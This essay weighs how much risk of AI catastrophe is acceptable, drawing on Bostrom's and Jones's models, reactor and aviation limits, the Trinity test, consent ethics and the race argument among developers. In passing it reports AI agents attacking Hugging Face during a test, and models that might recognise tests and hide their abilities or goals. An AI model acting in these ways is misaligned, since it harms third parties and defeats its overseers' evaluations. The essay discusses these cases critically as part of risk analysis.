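The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make the danger widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people already die every day. At that rate, Häggström's 8,000 expected deaths are about as many as now occur in a little over an hour. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity with a patient who has severe heart disease and is considering a dangerous operation.

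The simplest version of the argument concerns one person who cares only about how long she lives. Let L0 be the number of years she can expect to live without the technology, L1 the number she can expect if it works, and p the chance that it kills her at once. Building it gives her (1 − p) × L1 years on average, so it is better than never building it if

p < 1 − L0/L1.

If she has 40 years left and the technology would give her 80, she should accept any risk below 50%. If it would give her 1,000 years, the limit rises to 96%. Bostrom uses 1,400 years, roughly how long people would live on average if their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and gets a limit of 97%. Even if the technology gave her only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

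The acceptable risk depends on a person's age. If the technology would let everyone live another 80 years, a 20-year-old who would otherwise expect 60 should accept a risk of up to 25%, and an 85-year-old who would otherwise expect six should accept more than 90%. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to hurry. He adds that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should build sooner.

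The limit stays high even with less optimistic figures. Suppose a successful superintelligence had only a 10% chance of extending her life to 1,000 years, and that otherwise she would still get 40. She would then get 136 years on average, and the limit would still be 71%.

A better objection is that people do not value their lives in this way. Bostrom himself says that few people would accept a bet with an even chance of dying today or doubling their remaining life from 40 years to 80. In later versions of his model, each extra year counts for a little less than the one before, which makes waiting more attractive but does not overturn his main results.

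### Building now or building later

The formula compares building now with never building, but developers can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so about 1.6% of the people alive today would die during a two-year delay. If lifespan is all that matters and success would lengthen it enormously, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

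Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% today and would be 8% in two years. Of every 1,000 people now alive, 900 can expect to benefit if developers build now. If they wait, 984 survive the delay and 92% of those, or 905, can expect to benefit, so waiting is slightly better. If the risk would fall only to 9%, 895 can expect to benefit from waiting, and building now is better.

The same assumptions that make a 96% risk acceptable when the alternative is never building can therefore justify a two-year delay that lowers the risk by 1.6 percentage points. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If two years halved his figure of 25%, and if that figure measured the risk of everyone dying, the risk would fall by 12.5 points, about eight times the reduction needed to justify the delay. Anthropic's six-week postponement would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a tenth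 of a point.

Bostrom's model is more elaborate. He assumes that safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed fraction each year, then works out how long to wait. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before he adjusts for quality of life or for people's preference for benefits that come sooner:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
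|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build at once | Build at once | Build at once | Build at once |
| 10% | Build at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research does not reduce the risk, waiting leads to more deaths and has no benefit. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and research is slow but still useful.

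The short waits Bostrom recommends depend heavily on a simplification. He gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. The real figure is about 0.8%, since most people alive today are fairly young, so his model overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, he recommends waiting eight months. If we put 0.8% into the same formula, the wait becomes nearly eleven years. The right wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but it would still be years.

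The results also depend on superintelligence being the only way to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that if narrower AI tools or ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people could expect to still be alive then.

He sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence and then pause briefly before deploying it. He thinks researchers would learn most during that pause because they could test the actual system. Amodei gives a similar reason for why he supports slowing down now but saw little point in it in 2023. But a system may be dangerous even before it is deployed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a more capable system might do its worst damage while researchers were still studying it.

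Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. Jack Clark of Anthropic was less cautious in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026), where he summarised the paper under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

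### What economic growth is worth

Bostrom's figures are so high because he weighs lives against much longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones also considers what happens if AI mainly makes people richer. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year people use it. He chose the 1% figure for illustration and calls it "completely made up".

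Jones compares money with lives by using what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying. This implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people become richer, extra money adds less to their lives, so they should be less willing to risk their lives for more of it. In his model, the growth rate is ten times the risk, so people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

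How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If every doubling of their consumption makes them happier by the same amount, they should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a standard assumption that extra money loses value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If it loses value faster still, the total risk is 2%. These results all rest on an invented extinction risk of 1% a year. If the risk were 2% a year, they should never start, because growth would be only five times the risk and a year of life is already worth six years' consumption.

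In a second model, people take the whole risk at once. On the two more cautious assumptions about money, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% or 1.9% for an AI that brings rapid growth. Infinite wealth would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because the benefit a person can get from money is limited. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limits for rapid growth rise to 29% and 26.5%.

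Amodei's 25% estimate would just pass that last test, even if it were entirely a risk of extinction. But a developer could not rely on this, because Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting. He says calculations like his apply once the risk cannot fall further, and Amodei thinks it still can.

### What the calculations leave out

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. If future generations count too, the deaths that occur during a delay matter much less by comparison, because they do not prevent future generations from existing. The main drawback of delay is then the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% a year, a two-year delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk from AI by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.6 when only living people count. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very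 long delays could be best from this point of view.

Some risk remains acceptable even when future people are counted, because AI might protect them from other dangers. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who valued their own survival should gamble more. When Jones gave the future much more weight, the acceptable risk fell if AI only made people richer, but rose above 90% if AI also halved the death rate, because so many later generations would live longer. It seems more reasonable to doubt a method that recommends a 90% risk of extinction than to take the risk.

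People also care about things besides how long they live. Suppose everyone on Earth has a separate 10% chance of dying this year. About 800 million people would die, but the others would bury them, raise their children and finish some of their work. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone dies together. Each person's life expectancy is the same in both cases, so the two are equally bad under both Jones's model and the simple formula. Jones acknowledges that many people think otherwise and that their view could justify lower limits on risk. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom accepts that people may not want the world to end and says he would not argue that his paper's point of view is the correct one. Another reply, on GreaterWrong's copy of the paper, is that voters and governments usually take an even narrower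 view, since they care little about people in other countries. That is a fair criticism of governments, but it doesn't defend the model.

Each of these limits is useful only if someone can tell whether the real risk is above or below it. Häggström judges the risk to be in double digits but refuses to calculate it. When a reader of his newsletter pressed him, he replied that he could easily improvise a calculation, but that it would only add false precision to his argument. The reader thought that a claim of more than 10% ought to come with a calculation that others could check and improve. Häggström's position is more honest than inventing a figure, but it also means that nobody can show him to be wrong. Published models can also contain errors. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses, then reported nine months later that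 a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was best.

The calculations also treat the risk as given. Amodei denies that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", though he accepts that the risk can never be zero. This is a fair criticism of Jones's first model, in which the yearly risk never changes, but it applies less to Bostrom's, which is largely about how quickly safety work reduces the risk.

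Amodei's point also doesn't remove the need for a limit. Some risk remains after a company has made all its choices, and the company has to decide whether that risk is small enough. Anthropic doesn't control its rivals' choices either.

### The limits for reactors and aircraft

Regulators of other dangerous technologies set numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to the core, and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity. American and European aviation regulators want any fault that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this limit on the accident record of the time. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of those. The regulators divided that rate among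 the perhaps one hundred faults that could be fatal on a large aircraft.

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years works out to about 1% a year. That is a thousand times the benchmark for a large radioactive release from a nuclear reactor. Regulators usually demand a lower probability when more people could die, and no reactor accident could kill everyone, so the limit for extinction would be lower still.

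A defender of AI could reply that these limits suit technologies with modest benefits. Other kinds of power station can replace a reactor, whereas superintelligence might end most disease. Strict limits can also cause deaths, for example by leading a country to build coal plants, whose smoke kills people every year, instead of reactors. These are reasons to allow a higher limit for AI than for a reactor, but a limit a thousand times higher would need a very strong argument.

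The deeper difference is that engineers can estimate a reactor's risk. They know how often pumps and valves fail, and they combine those rates to estimate how often enough of them would fail together to cause an accident. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI system tries to escape human control and succeeds. British safety law has a rule that depends less on a precise estimate. An operator must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", even when they are already below the permitted maximum. By that standard, an AI company could not defend a risk merely by saying it was under 2% if a few more months of work would have reduced it.

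### The Trinity test

Physicists working on the atomic bomb faced a decision of this kind in 1942. At a meeting in Berkeley, California, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to make the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world and kill everyone. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, was worried enough to travel across the country to consult Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself.

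Compton seems to have set a limit on the risk he would accept. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that chance equals about 7,000 expected deaths, close to the total that troubled Häggström. Bethe later rejected the story and said the calculations had shown that ignition was impossible, not merely unlikely.

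Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, studied the problem in more detail. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were greater at any temperature. They nevertheless ended their report by writing, in a passage Häggström quotes, that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

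That report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so the people who approved it cannot have read the report's caveat. The report also dealt with bombs much larger than the first one. It is therefore weaker evidence of recklessness than it first appears, though it shows that some doubt remained among the physicists who knew the problem best.

The night before the test, Enrico Fermi annoyed General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project, by offering to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy the world or only New Mexico. Groves and Oppenheimer, by then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, made the final decision to go ahead. They waited for a storm to pass and set off the bomb at 5:30 in the morning on 16 July 1945. President Truman was in Germany for the Potsdam conference, waiting to hear the result. Almost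 nobody in Congress, and none of the public, knew there was a decision to make.

Bethe was right, but a calculation that gives a tiny probability may be wrong. In 1954, bomb designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that experts have missed something important, we learn little from their estimate of one in a million.

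Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The report said that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and OpenAI released the model. The physicists were in a stronger position because they could calculate the result from well-tested laws about how hot gases lose energy, whereas no such laws predict what an AI system will do.

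### Who should have to prove what

When nobody can measure the risk, it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. If critics must prove that AI is dangerous, developers may continue until something terrible happens, whereas requiring developers to prove that it is safe may force them to stop, perhaps for a long time. Häggström puts the burden on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate, prior to deployment, that the risk is small".

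Bostrom's argument suggests that people who want to delay superintelligence should have to justify themselves too, because if it would save 170,000 lives a day, each day of delay would let that many people die. A demand for proof of safety can also be impossible to meet, since nobody can prove that a technology will never cause a catastrophe.

Medicine already deals with a similar conflict between delay and safety. In the United States, a drug company must provide strong evidence from trials that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, although some patients die while they wait. The company doesn't have to prove that the drug can never hurt anyone. Like drug companies, AI companies know the most about their products and profit from them. The case for making AI companies show their evidence is stronger, because one possible mistake is so much worse than the other. If society waits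 two years for no good reason, about 1.6% of people die who might have lived much longer. If it builds too soon, everyone may die, with no chance to correct the mistake.

The burden would be hard for developers to meet with the tests they use now. Häggström argues that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter in use. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide its abilities or goals. Researchers could then trust the results only if they already knew that the model was not deceiving them, which is part of what they are trying to find out. Testing is still useful, because a failed test is a clear warning, as several were in 2026. But his argument means that a model's good results are weaker evidence of safety than its bad results are of danger.

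Häggström also warns his critics not to assume the risk is low just because he cannot calculate it. His own side should be equally careful, because a developer's failure to prove its model safe does not show that the model is likely to kill everyone. It shows only that the developer should not yet be allowed to deploy the model, whoever is entitled to set the standard.

A fair standard would have to consider the benefits of delay as well as the level of risk. A developer could show that its model's risk was below some limit and still be wrong to go ahead, if another year of safety work would save more lives than the delay would lose. On the simple model above, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The developer would therefore need to explain why another year would not reduce the risk by that much.

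## Consent to a risk that falls on everyone

Even if a developer could show that its risk was small and that another year's delay would hardly reduce it, other people could still object that the developer was risking their lives without asking them. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made this objection in a podcast quoted by a Daily Maverick columnist. He said that about six people were determining the future of eight billion, and that leaders of the top laboratories believed there was a 20% chance that AI would wipe everyone out. "Did they ask us?" he said. The leaders' published figures vary more than Harris implied, but his objection would be much the same if the chance were 5%.

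The argument behind it has four steps:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent.
2. Building frontier AI exposes everyone to such a risk.
3. Nobody has asked them for their consent.
4. So it is wrong to build frontier AI.

A developer who puts the risk at 10% or 25% can't easily deny the second step. The third is close to the truth. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* recalls that Sam Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. Truthdig says OpenAI never did this. Altman also said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. The first step is hard to defend as it stands, though it sounds obvious.

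### Why nobody can have a veto

The idea that consent is required comes largely from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it replaced the older view that the doctor knows best during the twentieth century. Under the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, the voluntary consent of the human subject is "absolutely essential". Asveld's *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (2006) notes that others later proposed informed consent as a way to legitimise the risks of new technology.

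A patient who refuses an operation decides mainly for herself, and the surgeon can still operate on other patients. But nobody can refuse the risk from AI for herself alone, because the only way to spare her is not to build it. This leads to a dilemma that Häggström takes from Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead, and the technological progress that made societies rich would stop. If people do not have a veto, Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent, because the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

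Unanimous consent is very unlikely among eight billion people, even if almost everyone would agree. If each person independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000.

Giving everyone a veto is too strong a rule even for projects that might kill everyone, at least when taking the risk protects people from a worse one. A critic of AI could limit the veto to such projects, so that bridges and vaccines could go ahead and only a few projects would need universal agreement. But suppose an asteroid large enough to kill everyone has an even chance of hitting the Earth, and a mission to deflect it has a 1% chance of steering it into us when it would have missed. One person who distrusted rockets could veto the mission and leave everyone else facing the larger danger.

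Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher who gave individual rights great weight, could not make the first step absolute either. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a line around each person that others may not cross without permission. He recognized that risk was a serious problem for this view. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, even a small harm can be a violation, so it is hard to explain why a small chance of a large harm is allowed. Nozick found no principled way to set the level of risk at which an action becomes impermissible. Trains endanger passers-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers in the gun, yet a society may allow trains and forbid the game because trains are useful.

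Charles Fried, a legal philosopher whom Nozick discusses, suggested that we may drive past pedestrians without asking them because people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. Each person gains the freedom to drive in exchange for putting up with other drivers. Nozick objected that children who are killed before they grow up never get that freedom. Fried's argument fits frontier AI much worse than it fits driving. A 10% chance of killing everyone is not a normal risk, and a baker in Lagos does nothing that puts Anthropic's engineers in comparable danger. She might still gain from AI, but then the justification for the risk is those benefits rather than a freedom that both sides share.

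The first step therefore needs an exception, so that exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent is wrong unless there is a strong enough justification, such as protecting them from something worse. This version is much easier to believe, but the conclusion no longer follows directly, because a critic also has to show that the risk is unjustified, as with the charge of recklessness.

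### Paying people for the risk

Nozick asks why people should not be allowed to violate others' rights as long as they compensate them afterwards. Part of his answer is that some injuries cannot be compensated, so a rule that allowed them only with compensation would in effect forbid them. Extinction is the clearest example of an injury that cannot be compensated.

For ordinary deaths, he describes a partial way round the problem. The law could require payment to the victim's estate, and a person could sell the right to that payment while alive, so she would benefit whether or not she was killed. This doesn't work for extinction, because the buyer would die too, making the right worthless.

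Nozick's other option is to pay everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not they come to harm. Charles Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of an American's life gives a rough idea of the price. At that rate, someone with 40 years left would want about $100,000 to accept a 1% chance of death. Paying that to eight billion people would take $800 trillion, about seven times the world's annual economic output. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public would come to about $10 each, enough to pay for a one-in-a-million chance of death. People in poorer countries might accept less, but it would be ugly to expose them to a larger risk for that reason.

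When compensation replaces consent, whoever imposes the risk also decides how much compensation is enough. This is true even if a developer offers cures instead of cash, and many people might value the cures at more than $100,000. Nozick points out that if victims receive only enough to leave them no worse off, all the gains from the exchange go to the other side. In a real negotiation, the people at risk could hold out for a share of those gains. They might ask for cheap medicines, part of the profits or another two years of safety work.

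He also thought that some acts cause so much fear that a society may forbid them even if it could fully compensate the victims. A woman who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and won $2,000 in court might think him lucky. But if a stranger told her that he might break her arm next month, and would pay her $2,000 if he did, she would spend the month afraid. Chief executives who announce a one-in-four chance of disaster put people in a similar position, but unlike the stranger, they could not compensate the people they harmed.

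On Nozick's view, the public would not have to pay a developer to stop. He considers a factory owner who wants to use an efficient process that is very risky but harmless if all goes well. If the neighbours prevent the owner from using it, he says, they would "surely not" have to compensate him for his losses.

### Whether using AI counts as consent

Developers can't get everyone's explicit agreement, so they might look for another kind of consent. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examines the possible kinds of consent to projects that would deliberately alter the climate. These projects are perhaps the closest parallel to AI, because nobody on Earth could avoid their effects.

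One possibility is tacit consent, which we infer from what people do and which Wong calls implied consent. But using a chatbot does not show that someone accepts a risk of extinction, even though hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, most of them voluntarily. A student who asks a chatbot to check her essay agrees only to the product's terms of use, and she would be in exactly as much danger if she stopped using it. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 about the claim that citizens consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who does not accept the captain's authority just because he doesn't jump into the sea.

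Warnings sometimes shift responsibility onto the people who hear them. In T. M. Scanlon's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of contractualism, a city has to remove hazardous waste and tells residents to stay indoors. Someone who climbs over the barriers out of curiosity cannot blame the officials, because they gave her a real opportunity to avoid the danger. AI companies cannot offer people that opportunity.

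We could also infer consent from other risks that people accept. About one American in 8,000 dies on the roads each year, and Americans still drive. Evan Hubinger's figure of 1% a year for AI is roughly 80 times as high, so the comparison would count against developers. Wong doubts that such comparisons show consent. They work only if someone can measure both risks on the same scale, which is hardly possible when nobody knows the probability, and if people who accept a risk in one part of life would accept it in another. Relying on them also leaves the decision to whichever experts measure the risks.

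### What people would reasonably accept

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim because the victim would agree if she were awake. This is hypothetical consent, and it avoids the practical problem of asking everyone. But Wong points out that nobody has actually agreed to anything. If the reason to go ahead is that the operation is good for the patient, her imaginary consent seems to add nothing. The surgeon also relies on hypothetical consent only because the victim can't answer. An AI developer that relies on it has chosen not to ask the public, who can answer.

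Philosophers nevertheless take seriously a related idea, contractualism. Scanlon's version judges an act by whether it follows rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only to how a rule affects her personally, and the strongest individual objection wins. Ten people cannot add up their small complaints to outweigh one person's large one. This protects individuals from being sacrificed for the general good.

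Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk, as Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. Ex ante contractualists judge a rule by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, while ex post contractualists judge it by the complaints of the people who end up harmed.

Suikkanen retells an example from Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one leg of each child. The other would give each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leave them unharmed. Beforehand, the second vaccine is the better bet for every child, so on the ex ante view nobody can object to it. But about 1,000 children would die if it were used, and each of them would have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. The ex post view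 therefore seems to require the first vaccine, which most people would find hard to accept.

The ex ante view has trouble with a different case. Suppose doctors forced a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful and dangerous experiments. If the experiments led to enough cures, everyone's prospects would improve, so nobody could object beforehand. Scanlon at first rejected the ex ante view for this reason, though Suikkanen reports that he later accepted it. Korbinian Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should keep to the ex post view.

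### A patient and a 20-year-old

Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that if it goes well, it will cure most diseases but won't stop ageing. If it goes well, a terminally ill woman of 50 with one year to live would live another 30 years. A healthy 20-year-old who can expect 60 more years would get 65.

Building advanced AI gives the patient an average of 27 more years of life instead of one, and the 20-year-old 58.5 instead of 60. The patient therefore has a strong reason to accept the gamble, while the 20-year-old can reasonably refuse it.

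On the ex ante view, the patient loses 26 expected years if nobody builds the technology, and the 20-year-old loses one and a half if somebody does. The patient has the stronger complaint, so on this view building the technology is justified. This would be true even if there were a thousand healthy 20-year-olds for every patient, because complaints are compared one by one, not added together. A theory designed to protect individuals from the majority would then let the interests of a few dying people justify endangering everyone.

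A contractualist can dispute this result. If developers could build narrower medical tools, or cut the risk sharply within a few months, the patient's complaint against those alternatives would be much weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that people may object to what a rule implies about them as well as to its effect on their well-being. The 20-year-old could say that a rule allowing a company to risk her life without asking her treats her life as the company's property. I find this objection more convincing than the one based on her losing a year and a half, because it would still apply if the gamble slightly favoured her.

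The ex post view gives the opposite answer. The 20-year-old loses 60 years if the gamble fails, while the patient loses 29 if nobody builds the technology. The 20-year-old therefore has the larger complaint, even if the chance of disaster is one in a trillion. Aaron James describes the general difficulty in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). The risks in most public policy are hard to justify under a theory based on the complaints of actual victims, but a theory based only on expected outcomes starts to resemble ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

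AI also differs from the vaccine in how the risk is distributed, which matters to both views. Among a million children, some are almost certain to die, and part of the case for the ex post view is that we know there will be victims even though we can't name them. With AI, there is a 90% chance of no victims and a 10% chance that everyone is a victim. That makes it more like another of Frick's cases, in which a child called Clara chooses between the same two vaccines for herself. If she takes the risky one and dies, she was unlucky, but nobody wronged her. The comparison only partly supports developers, because Clara made her own choice.

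Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they have to live under. On his view, people could have a complaint even if AI turned out well, much as pedestrians can complain about a drunk driver who happened to miss them. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests instead that we should discount a complaint only for objective chance, not for our ignorance. If today's alignment methods will fail on a superintelligence, they may be bound to fail, and the 10% would reflect only our ignorance. The 20-year-old's complaint would then not be discounted at all.

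Hypothetical consent therefore can't settle whether to build. What people would choose if they didn't know whether they were the patient or the 20-year-old depends on how many of each there are, how much risk we assume people would tolerate, and what they value. Wong doubts that any set of imagined conditions could be acceptable to people with very different ideas of a good life, and some people do not want to live for centuries. The test works better for ruling out particular choices. If a six-month delay would halve the risk, almost everyone except those about to die would want it, and a developer who refused to wait could not claim that people would accept its decision.

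### Collective consent

Häggström thinks AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent" before they go ahead, although he concludes that informed consent, as medicine understands it, is the wrong test for technologies that affect whole societies. Even if nobody dies, he argues, the companies' plans would upend the labour market and transform every part of society, so it seems unjust to proceed without asking. He wanted AI risk to be at the centre of election campaigns and voters to understand it, and wrote in August 2025 that neither was the case.

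His appeal to social upheaval is too broad by itself, because it would also apply to the steam engine and the internet, which changed working life enormously without a vote. The case for asking the public first is stronger with AI because the change may come within a few years, may be impossible to reverse, and may kill people who wanted no part in it.

It is also doubtful whether collective consent is really consent, and Wong notes that philosophers dispute it. If 60% of voters accept a 5% risk of extinction, the other 40% have not agreed to it and can't opt out. Hansson's objection applies to them as much as to people nobody asked. The vote can give someone the standing to decide, but Wong distinguishes this from justifying the risk to each person who bears it. Some researchers on geoengineering have therefore given up on informed consent and ask instead whether the institutions that made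 the decision were legitimate, represented everyone affected and respected their rights. A majority would still not be entitled to approve just anything. Wong mentions slavery as something that consent cannot normally justify, and a reckless gamble with a minority's lives may be another.

A vote also differs from consent in what it lets people decide. Someone asked for consent accepts or refuses a proposal that others have written. Wong points out that consenting to a proposal doesn't mean having taken part in developing it. If the public were asked only whether OpenAI may release a finished model, people could not choose a slower schedule, a narrower system or a different way of sharing the benefits.

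Häggström could be wrong in either direction. If individual consent is necessary after all, neither an election nor a government could authorise companies to build frontier AI while its risk remained serious. The dying patient would have to wait until the risk was small enough that nobody's consent was needed.

If the public's consent is unnecessary, developers may proceed whenever the risk is justified, as a careful driver may pass a pedestrian without stopping to ask. The public could then complain that a company had judged the risk badly, but not that it had failed to ask. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, defend a limited version of this view for geoengineering. They argue that a refusal can be overridden when it comes from the main contributors to the emissions that created the climate crisis. This argument gives AI companies little help, because the companies created the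 danger and most of the people who might refuse a superintelligence had no part in it.

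## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A developer that can't get everyone's consent can still argue that refusing to build advanced AI would protect nobody, because another company would build it. Sam Altman reasoned this way before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so he would prefer that Google not be first. The email later became public in a lawsuit between the two men.

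Most developers now defend their work with some version of this argument:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whatever we do.
2. It will be safer, or in better hands, if we are among the builders.
3. We may do what lowers the total risk.
4. So we may build it.

The first step in the argument is the claim that someone else would build advanced AI anyway, which excuses very little by itself. A thief who takes an unlocked bicycle is still a thief, even if someone else would have stolen it by evening. Developers have a better argument than the thief because they also claim that things will go better if they take part.

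The "someone else" is a less careful company in the commercial version of the argument and an authoritarian state, usually China, in the geopolitical version. Amodei relies on both. He wrote in September that a refusal to build might leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and he also thinks a careful company can improve its competitors. The two versions call for different remedies. A law that slowed every American laboratory equally would remove most of the commercial excuse, but it would not slow Chinese laboratories.

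### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its strategy a race to the top, which means making rivals safer by competing with them at the frontier under stricter practices. In his November essay, Amodei says this works by example and through competition for staff, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice.

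Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. For example, Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thought that by waiting, Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months. He also said that its safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against it.

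These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but weaker evidence that its rivals became safer. A rival that wins customers by being less strict is moving away from safety.

Amodei admits a "real tension" in the strategy. It works better for the leading company, but leading also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If the safety practices at the "top" are still far from good enough, as he believes, that is a bad trade. He also points out that Amodei thinks a company in second place can still get others to improve their safety practices, though less powerfully, which makes it harder to justify being first.

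### When joining the race lowers the risk

Whether a careful company makes the world safer depends on how much it hurries the others. Here is an example with invented numbers. Without the careful company, the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If it joins, it has an even chance of being the first to build the dangerous system, and in that case the risk is 10%. But its presence makes the others cut corners, so if one of them builds first, the risk is r. The total risk is then

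0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × r,

which is less than 20% only if r is less than 30%.

If competition raises the others' risk from 20% to 25%, the total risk is 17.5% and the company has helped. If it raises their risk to 35%, the total is 22.5%, and everyone would have been safer without the careful company, even if it kept all its promises.

The result depends on how likely the company is to build first. If its chance is only 20%, the others' risk has to stay below 22.5%. The company may also have to hurry to keep up. If that raises its own risk from 10% to 18%, the limit for the others falls to 22%, even if the company has a 50% chance of building first.

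A successful race to the top would strengthen the company's case for joining. If the other developers copied enough of its practices to bring their risk down to 15%, joining would make the world safer even if the company never built anything first.

Instead of joining or staying out entirely, the same people could also have published safety research from a university or advised governments. If that alone had cut the risk to 18%, the company would have to keep the others' risk below 26% to do better. Nobody can measure any of these numbers, and the company making the estimates has a financial interest in the answer.

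### What careful companies have done to the field

There is some evidence that rivals copy good practices. Three months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a similar framework, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped, but the British government had also asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

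Amodei's September 2026 proposal for embedded evaluators is a clearer case. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit the evaluators, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join the call for an industry-wide slowdown, and argued that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. So one company's example can influence others already inclined to follow it, but the least careful company can ignore it, and that company's behaviour may matter most.

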